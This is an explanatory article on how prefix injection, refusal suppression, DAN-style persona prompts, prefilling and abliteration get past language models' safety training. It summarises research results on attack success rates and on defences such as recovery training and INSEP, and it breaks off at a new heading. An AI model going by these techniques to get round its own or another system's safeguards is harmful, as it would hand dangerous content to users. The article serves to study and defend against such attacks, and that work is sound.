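# Prefix injection, refusal suppression and persona prompts: how these jailbreaks work and how collected examples are used to test and train language models

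## What are these prompts, and why does safety training leave room for them?

A jailbreak is a rewording of a request, meant to make a language model answer when its safety training taught it to refuse. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Jailbreaks began to circulate on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many were written in plain English, and many were templates with an empty slot for any request.

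Prefix injection asks the model to begin its reply with specific words that sound like agreement, as though it had already started to answer. Refusal suppression sets style or wording rules that forbid the usual forms of refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a character who supposedly has no rules; the best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A developer-mode prompt is a persona prompt that pretends someone has switched on an unrestricted mode of the product.

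These jailbreaks are text that a user types to change what the model writes in response, and they don't involve breaking into a computer. They can work because of how a model generates text and how it learns to refuse requests.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model predicts text. It takes in a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of small steps:

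$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it, including the tokens it has just written. A plain chat model has no separate mechanism for choosing between answering and refusing. A refusal is a reply that opens with something like "I'm sorry", and a different opening changes the probabilities of everything after it. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they reply, but they generate that reasoning in the same way.

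*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge and abilities by learning to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, so it answers a question when it might previously have continued with more questions. Neither stage limits what the model will help with, so developers add safety training as the third.

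The data for this last stage typically pair a request with a preferred reply and a less preferred one. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred reply. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap in probability between the two replies, relative to the model before this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is usually a refusal, and refusals vary little in their wording.

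A chat product also divides the text into a system message with the operator's standing instructions, a user's turn with the request, and an assistant's turn where the model writes. Special marker tokens separate these parts, but the model still processes the whole conversation as one sequence. Refusal can depend partly on these markers, which users never see. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three open models the same harmful requests with and without the markers that close the user's turn. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2-Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3-Instruct 8B.

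### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) set the terms for most later discussion. It describes a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a refused request P by submitting a modified prompt P′. In this setup, the attacker has only the chat window and cannot see the model's weights, change the system message or edit earlier turns. This excludes prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply directly, through an interface or local software, instead of asking the model for them. The description also separates jailbreaks from the adversarial examples of older research, which are meant to make a model err, because a jailbreak is meant to elicit something the model can already do well.

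Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim, not the person trying to get round the rules. Someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads as it works, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page on which a stranger has planted a line telling the assistant to forward the user's messages. Some developers train models to rank their inputs for this reason. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, describe a hierarchy in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that puts system instructions above user instructions and both above third-party text. Researchers do not always distinguish between the two terms. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, cite a well-known study of DAN prompts as an example of prompt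 injection.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims usually agree. A jailbreak can set them against each other, by making refusal the kind of reply that the other two kinds of training penalise heavily. The conflict is visible in the training target of InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which, according to Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 builds. Roughly, that training maximises

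$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{distance from the earlier model} \;+\; \gamma \cdot \text{fit to pretraining text}$$

where β and γ are weights that the developer sets. The reward term can favour a refusal, while the other two terms hold the model close to what it was before. Safety is therefore something the training trades off, even when the training goes exactly as intended.

Prefix injection exploits this conflict in two ways. The instruction to begin with certain words looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has opened agreeably, a refusal is also an unlikely continuation, given the text the model was pretrained on. Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. Its rules lower the probability of the tokens that open a typical refusal, and a reply that opens differently tends to continue into an answer. Wei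 and colleagues explain persona prompts by the same conflict. DAN gives detailed instructions for playing a part, which engages instruction following, and it asks for a label in front of each answer, which works much like an injected prefix. The developer-mode prompts they tested also combine role-play instructions with a required label.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. The standard example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random characters. A large model may have seen enough Base64 during pretraining to read a request written in it, but the safety data probably contained none. Ciphers, less common languages and unusual output formats can cause the same problem.

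*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses this division, classifying prefix injection and refusal suppression under competing objectives and Base64 under mismatched generalisation.

The two explanations are perhaps best treated as pressures that can act on the same prompt, though, and they are hardest to separate in persona prompts. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the 2023 experiment, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. If adding role-play examples to the training fixes the weakness, then the weakness came at least partly from a lack of such examples.

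### The 2023 experiment

To test their account, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One method is a control that submits the bare request. Others are attacks altered to show which part of them matters, such as versions of prefix injection and refusal suppression with the supposedly active part replaced or reversed. The rest include simple attacks, combinations of them, attacks that a model helped to write, and four popular role-play prompts from the sharing site Jailbreak Chat, which the researchers picked by their standing there on 13 April 2023. One method changes the system message, so the researchers ran it only on the OpenAI models and acknowledged that it breaks their definition of an attack.

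They used two sets of requests. The curated set has 32 requests, including all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from a collection that Anthropic paid to gather.

people to provoke its models into harmful replies. These are hard targets, since the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The held-out set has 317 requests. GPT-4 generated the candidates, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at this set until they had collected their data, and they used it only for the three strongest attacks, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

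They ran the models in late April and early May 2023, set to always pick the most probable token, and labelled every response by hand. A response counted as a refusal if the model declined the harmful part, even if it answered some harmless part. It counted as a success for the attack if it was harmful and on topic. They labelled everything else "unclear", including replies that missed the point and replies from models that could not decode the prompt. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness, so a success shows that the model stopped refusing but gives little information about how dangerous the answer was.

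The curated set has 32 requests, so each one changes a score by about 3 percentage points. Scores of 22% and 25% differ by only one request, seven versus eight, which is too little to interpret. If we treat the 32 requests as a random sample, though they are not quite one, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. Wei and colleagues give margins of 3 to 4 points for the held-out set.

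On each of the three models, every curated request succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks. On the held-out set, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. These success rates depend on the attacker having several tries, and no single method matched them consistently. The models are long out of date. For newer ones, the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that safeguards are improving, but that those of every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

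### What open models have added

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude are closed. If refusals return when a prompt is altered, the altered part mattered, but this does not show that two objectives were in conflict inside the model. They asked for studies on models whose internals researchers could examine, and several have followed.

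The most direct support for competing objectives comes from Deng and colleagues, who tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found that moving a cue to start answering from inside the user's turn to after it substantially raised the jailbreak success rate. They then looked for the attention heads responsible (small components that carry information between positions in the text) by switching heads off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the success rate, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered the rate. Llama's baseline success rate was 16% on AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut the rate to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads fivefold raised it to 64.2%.

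This is partly circular, because the researchers first sorted the heads by their effect on success. But a steering method built on those heads worked far better than the same method built on randomly chosen ones, which is hard to explain if the labels meant nothing. The study covers one kind of jailbreak on two fairly small models, and Deng and colleagues leave role play to future work.

Other researchers have asked whether a jailbroken model still registers that a request is harmful. The usual tool is a difference of averages. Run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, record the internal activations $h$ at a chosen token, and subtract:

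$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless})$$

Researchers can measure how far a new prompt lies along a direction in the model's internal space, or push the activations along that direction and see what changes. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request cluster mainly by harmfulness, while those at the end of the template markers cluster by whether the model is about to refuse.

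To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, so that "yes" became the right reply to a harmful request. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction made the model agree that it was harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce "no", which sounds like a refusal but here means that the request is harmless. They found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place.

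In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for particular attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while hiding the request in a programming task lowered both. This fits the 2023 paper well. With the persona prompt, the safety objective appears to lose to a competing one, whereas the programming task seems to present the request in a form that safety training never taught the model to recognise.

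Neither explanation obviously predicts the results of a third attack, in which another model rewrote the request through repeated attempts. The harmfulness signal dropped and the refusal signal rose, yet the target model still answered. For both DAN and the rewritten requests, the two signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it from answering.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest instead that the two failures have a similar effect inside the model. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the thing to perform it on, and some pairings count as unsafe. They imitated competing objectives with prompts that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, and mismatched generalisation with prompts that used task symbols missing from the safety data. Successful attacks of either kind produced activations close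 to those of safe inputs, so the small change that safety training had made to the weights did not stop them.

That is hard to reconcile with a harmfulness signal that survives a DAN prompt. The artificial setting may partly explain the difference. Those models were trained to output one fixed token for anything unsafe, which did little to encourage a representation of harm separate from refusal. Jain and colleagues did confirm on Llama models that safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, but that is a weaker claim than the one about jailbreaks.

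*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) challenges mismatched generalisation as a full account. The study covered 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak transfers more readily when it is strong on the first model and when the two models represent text similarly. The paper concludes that the problem lies in the representations themselves, and not only in safety training failing to reach unfamiliar inputs. The correlation is useful but does not quite support that conclusion, because models with similar representations may well have similar gaps in their safety training, and jailbreaks would then transfer for the reason Wei and colleagues gave. Shida and colleagues claim that their results on gpt-oss-20b support mismatched generalisation, but a test of 70 prompts on a single model cannot settle much.

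### Whether larger models solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises, so a larger model trained towards the same target would have the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, since safety training has to cover each new ability. In their Base64 example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its responses were "unclear". GPT-4 could read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the curated requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, because a filter cannot flag harmful text in an encoding it cannot read. For competing objectives, they suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining.

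The comparison is limited because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its safety training as well as its abilities. The role-play prompts also worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, so the change to GPT-4 removed some vulnerabilities while introducing others.

The effect of scale is easier to isolate in tests that compare different sizes within one model family. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger size did not guarantee robustness for models fine-tuned as classifiers, and on one task it gave no benefit. Among the chat versions of Qwen2.5, however, larger models were steadily better at resisting attacks on StrongREJECT, a test built from harmful requests. This result counts against the claim that scale never helps, but it does not refute the 2023 argument that scale is insufficient.

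The best evidence on frontier models comes from people who attack them professionally. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute given after the release of GPT-5, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. He attributed such gains mainly to deliberate effort by the companies. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust in a public attack competition, but the link was weak. Davies reports an R² of 0.097, which means that capability scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

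Differences within a single model support the same conclusion. His team took about five hours to break one model on requests about biological misuse, where its developer had concentrated its defences, and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Some of that investment goes into separate classifiers that monitor the conversation from outside the model, so a product can take longer to break even if the model's own safety training has closed neither gap.

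## How does dictating the first words of a reply change the rest?

Prefix injection and prefilling both aim to start a reply with agreement. Prefix injection tells the model which words to begin with, but the model can ignore the instruction and refuse from the first token. Prefilling places those words in the assistant's turn, so the model can only continue from them.

Suppose that $x$ is the request and that the user has fixed the first $k$ tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$. The model picks its next token from the distribution

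$$p(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

After a prefilled opening, the model assigns the next token the same probabilities as if it had written the opening itself, because the calculation depends on the text and not on where the text came from. Prefilling makes the model continue from an opening it would rarely produce on its own, but it doesn't make an answer any more likely to follow that opening.

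Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model opens agreeably 2% of the time when it gets a certain harmful request, goes on to a full answer in 90% of those cases, and never answers after any other opening. It then answers 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%, of the time. If a user makes it open agreeably every time, it answers 90% of the time.

Prefix injection usually falls somewhere between the two. If the instruction got the model to use the requested opening 30% of the time and had no other effect, the answer rate would be 27%. It is doubtful that the instruction has no other effect, since it stays in the conversation and may affect everything the model writes afterwards.

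A developer can try to lower either the 2% or the 90%. The evidence suggests that safety training has mostly affected the 2%.

### Asking for an agreeable opening

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of a requested opening matters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of their 32 curated requests when the prompt asked for an agreeable opening, 6% when it asked for "Hello!" as the opening, and 3% when it contained only the request. Claude v1.3 answered none of the requests under any of these conditions.

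The GPT-4 result fits the explanation from competing objectives, since a refusal can follow a greeting quite naturally.

However, the three rates correspond to only seven, two and one requests. Even if the agreeable opening succeeded on every request where the greeting did, an exact test on the five remaining requests would give a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence on its own.

The success rates also don't distinguish between a model that declined to write the requested opening and one that wrote it and then refused anyway, because both count as refusals. Prefilling removes this ambiguity because every reply contains the opening. Deng and colleagues found that a cue to start answering works better after the user's turn than inside it, which suggests that some attempts fail because the model can decline to write the opening.

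Starting a reply with generic agreement is usually not enough to jailbreak newer open models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) wrote such agreement directly into the replies of six recent models and succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests. Openings that mentioned the subject of the request averaged 47.1%, so the effect seems to depend on more than agreement. Asking a model to begin with the same words would probably work less often, since the model could refuse.

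### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that the first few words matter so much because safety training takes a shortcut, changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and leaving most of what comes later as it was. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals are formulaic enough for such a shortcut to work. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with a single three-word phrase.

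Qi and colleagues then prefilled replies with the start of a refusal, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had gone through pretraining but no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with it, depending on the wording. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

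The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

To see whether real safety training does this, the researchers compared each base model with its safety-trained version, token by token. They fed both models the same harmful answer $h$ and measured how far apart their predictions were at each position $k$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

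$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Far into a harmful answer, each safety-trained model predicted the next token much as its base model would.

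This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a difference that fades similarly outside safety, so part of the pattern may come from chat training in general. Whatever the cause, the later tokens of a harmful answer remain largely unprotected.

The shortcut follows from how developers train models. Split a harmful answer into its first token $h_1$ and the rest:

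$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply to zero by bringing the probability of a harmful opening to zero, even if the model would always continue such an opening. Nothing in the usual data corrects that tendency to continue. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no correction for how it would continue one.

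Qi and colleagues found further evidence when they tried to remove Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of a reply close to the original model's predictions and constrained later tokens only weakly. After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Protecting five tokens preserved most of the refusals, which strongly suggests that the refusals depended mainly on those tokens. However, the model remains vulnerable to prefilling, because a user who can write the start of the reply can make the model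 continue from beyond the protected tokens.

### Training a model to turn back

If the problem is that models are never trained to refuse after they have started to answer, an obvious remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. These don't read like anything a person would write, which is partly intentional, since ordinary training data contains nothing similar.

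They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of the refusal $r$ after $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When $k$ is zero, the example is an ordinary refusal. The second term trains the model to keep giving its earlier replies $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

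They then prefilled harmful answers of different lengths on both versions of the model:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Success before recovery training | Success after recovery training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Before the extra training, prefilling five tokens produced most of the effect, and going from 20 to 40 tokens added almost nothing. After the training, the model usually switched to refusing where the prefilled text ended. In the invented example, this lowers the 90% figure.

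General usefulness seemed to fall only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's replies to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval doesn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though, so this result is weak evidence about over-refusal.

Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't write any of the assistant's turn. One attack samples many replies under different settings until one starts without a refusal, and its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Another uses an automated search for a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening more probable, and its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The smaller improvement on the second attack suggests that late refusals are only part of an adequate defence.

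The results also call for caution because the researchers tested only one small model and added the examples after its original safety training, which they could not access. The prefilled text in the test, like that in the training examples, consisted of the beginnings of harmful answers, and none of it was longer than the training had covered. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection, though the resulting rates of harmful answers were lower in several cases. Qi and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to the method may get past it.

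Later work has tried other ways to extend safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of a model's training examples. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, its method suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation, averaged over three models. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefilling to this stronger suppression. That is plausible, but the same training produced both changes, so the measurement can't show that one caused the other.

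*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) starts from the possibility that the model already has the information it needs to refuse partway through a reply. The method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then reads the model's activations there. Those activations clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was clearer the further the reply had gone. Activations at the reply's ordinary tokens separated the two much less clearly.

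This fits with two findings on other models. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal depends partly on the template markers, and Chua and colleagues found that signals of harmfulness and refusal return while a jailbroken model is writing. A model may continue a harmful reply even though a simple classifier could recognise the harm from the model's activations. The remedy's practical weakness is that someone has to insert the markers as the model runs, and a person running an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

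### Prefilling on recent open models

Anyone who runs a model locally can prefill its replies, which means writing the first words for it. On a hosted service, the company decides whether users can do this. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude as a way to steer its replies, and Struppek and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported it. A company that hosts a model can also filter its inputs and outputs. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such filters, because local users can switch them off.

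In the largest test of prefilling so far, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, with and without prefilling. They used 23 general strategies, which are types of opening not adapted to any particular model. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared five variants of each strategy for every request, making 115 openings per request.

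They counted an attempt as a success only if both of two automated judges rated the reply as sufficiently harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did. Write $S(r,a) = 1$ when strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the study reports two rates:

$$\text{best-strategy rate} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a)$$

$$\text{any-strategy rate} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_a S(r,a)$$

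The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who uses the single most effective strategy on every request. The any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who can try all 23 strategies on each request, so it is always at least as high.

With this many attempts, the any-strategy rate can be high even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 115 attempts about 97% of the time. To account for this, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without prefilling. The difference between the two results indicates how much prefilling itself helps.

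For some models, that difference was modest because they often gave harmful replies even without prefilling. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the bare requests, and most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high rates. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused the bare requests most consistently, so their results show the effect of prefilling more clearly.

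Among six large recent models, the best-strategy rate was over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The any-strategy rate was close to 100% for nearly all of them, and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The most effective strategy averaged 73.7% across the six models, while strategies that garbled the text did poorly.

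Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, the any-strategy rate was similar at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models it rose with size. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and safety training matter more than the number of parameters. They may be right, but any benefit of size would be hard to detect with the any-strategy rate near 100%. The best-strategy rate or the rate per attempt would be a fairer test.

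The results are harder to interpret for models that write out their reasoning before a final reply, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The researchers usually placed the prefilled words at the start of that reasoning. In the successful attempts, the harmful material typically appeared in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final reply. The researchers counted these attempts as successes because the harmful content was well organised and often took the form of instructions. This makes sense for an open model, whose user can read everything it writes, but the same success rate would overstate the danger on a service that hid the reasoning.

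GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently. When the researchers prefilled its reasoning, it usually explained why it could not help and then refused, and the any-strategy rate was only 25%. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final reply, the rate rose to at least 99%. The model's high best-strategy rate comes from this second method. Its safety therefore seems to depend heavily on a reasoning stage that a local user can skip.

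Skipping the reasoning made the model less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and almost all of the strategies cut that by 10 to 54 percentage points. This may not hinder attackers much, since many harmful requests call for recalled facts and little reasoning. The researchers also wrote an opening for this model that succeeded on 92.2% of requests and reduced the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. Openings written for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate on that model to 54.8%, and a further variant raised it to 83.8%.

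These last results count against treating resistance to general strategies as a sign that a model is secure. Still, Struppek and colleagues acknowledge progress, since Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS both required more effort than older models. The study's evidence of danger is also limited, because its requests were mostly general and not technically demanding, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

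Someone who has a model's weights can also use abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals permanently. A defence that stopped only prefilling would not prevent this. When the researchers compared the two methods, abliterated versions of GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3-Next models answered between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly what prefilling achieved with every strategy available. Another model compared the answers and rated the prefilled ones better for GPT-OSS and the abliterated ones better for Qwen3-Next.

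### Training against varied openings

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to defend against both in *INSEP*. They mainly target abliteration, which finds the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests and removes that direction from the weights. INSEP trains the model so that its activations for the two kinds of request overlap along this direction, which leaves the attacker with little to remove. It also uses a method from Qi and colleagues to train the model to refuse after an agreeable opening.

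The training set contains 86 openings in different tones and formats, and the software draws a new one for each harmful request at every step. This is meant to teach the model to refuse after agreement in general, not just after one familiar phrase. The researchers tested the model on openings they had kept out of training.

Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average harm score under prefilling was 0.036 with INSEP and 0.339 without any added defence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an automated classifier, so it isn't directly comparable with the success rates in Struppek and colleagues' study.

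Training on varied openings accounts for only part of that improvement. The full method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score under prefilling from 0.101 to 0.022. When Brugere and colleagues left out the varied openings, the score was 0.062, so about half of the reduction came from the rest of the training. Adding varied openings to ReFAT, another defence against abliteration, cut its score from 0.532 to 0.199. That was still higher than the undefended model's 0.101, because ReFAT by itself had made prefilling much more effective.

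A low harm score can also come from a model that refuses too much. A competing method, latent adversarial training, had an even lower average score of 0.003 under prefilling, but Llama-3.2-1B trained this way refused more than 85% of the harmless requests in the test. INSEP mostly avoided this problem. Its worst result was with Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests, while no undefended model refused more than about 10%.

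The prefilling test used only two forms of opening, one built on a phrase of acceptance and the other on a heading that restated the request. Struppek and colleagues found that simple agreement was among their least effective strategies, so INSEP has not yet been tested against the kinds of opening that worked best on recent models. It also hasn't been tested against openings written specifically to defeat it.

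INSEP also does little against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the seven defences in the comparison did much better, so someone who has the weights can still remove the protection by retraining the model.

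## Why does forbidding the words of a refusal sometimes produce an answer?

Refusal suppression excludes the usual refusals and leaves the model to begin in some other way, whereas prefix injection specifies the opening.

The prompt that Wei and colleagues tested told the model not to apologise or add disclaimers, not to use a few words that are common in refusals, and not to say anything negative about the subject of the request. An ordinary user might have a good reason to set any of these rules, for instance when asking for advertising copy. None of them mentions harm or tells the model to ignore its training.

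### From the rules to an answer

Wei and colleagues propose that obeying the rules makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and that the reply then tends to continue as it began.

Some invented numbers show how much the first step could achieve. Suppose a model's possible openings to a harmful request fall into three groups: those that refuse, with a probability of 0.90, those that hedge, with 0.06, and those that comply, with 0.04. The rules make the refusing openings twenty times less likely, which takes them to 0.045, and don't favour either of the other groups. The three numbers now add up to 0.145, so we divide by that total to get probabilities again:

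$$p(\text{comply}) = \frac{0.04}{0.045 + 0.06 + 0.04} \approx 0.28$$

Compliant openings rise from 4% to about 28%, although no rule required them. Refusing openings fall to 31%. Hedging becomes the most common opening, at 41%, so the outcome often depends on whether the model follows the hedge with an answer or a late refusal.

The same rules would have little effect on a model that was more likely to refuse in the first place. If the three probabilities were 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, a twentyfold cut in the first would raise compliance to only 0.2%. Two models could therefore follow the rules equally well but answer at very different rates.

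A model's refusals are also easier to rule out when they vary little, as with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which relies on two stock phrases. In the first example, suppose stock phrases account for 0.87 of the 0.90 and the rules don't affect the other refusals. Compliance then rises to 23%. If stock phrases account for only half of the 0.90, it rises to 7%. This suggests that training a model to refuse in more varied ways would help, although real rules stay in the conversation and may change far more than the opening.

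### Testing the rules in 2023

Wei and colleagues compared these rules with a reversed version that prompted the model to consider apologising, adding disclaimers and so on. They also tried style rules and several kinds of distraction. The table shows the share of the 32 curated requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
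| Nothing | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short words, no punctuation | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| A fixed data format | 34% | 9% | 28% |
| An unrelated task, then cancelled | 19% | 0% | 19% |

The reversed rules produced no harmful answers on any of the models, so the content of the rules matters. On GPT-4, the original rules produced harmful answers to eight requests and the reversed rules to none (exact test, p ≈ 0.008). On Claude, the counts were five and zero (p ≈ 0.06).

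But the reversed rules encourage the model to write something like a refusal, so they aren't a neutral baseline. The bare request is a fairer comparison, and it gives nearly the same result.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. In that prompt, Wei and colleagues added an unrelated writing task and then told the model to ignore it, which shouldn't make a refusal harder to write. GPT-4 still answered 19% of the requests, only two fewer requests than with the rules against refusal wording. Some of the effect on the two OpenAI models may therefore come from adding extra instructions of almost any kind. Claude answered no requests after the cancelled task, so its five answers under refusal suppression are better evidence that the rules themselves caused the effect.

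Prefix injection never worked on Claude, so a model can evidently resist a dictated opening and still be jailbroken by rules about wording. Wei and colleagues tried only one version of each attack, so other versions might give different results.

### Rules of style

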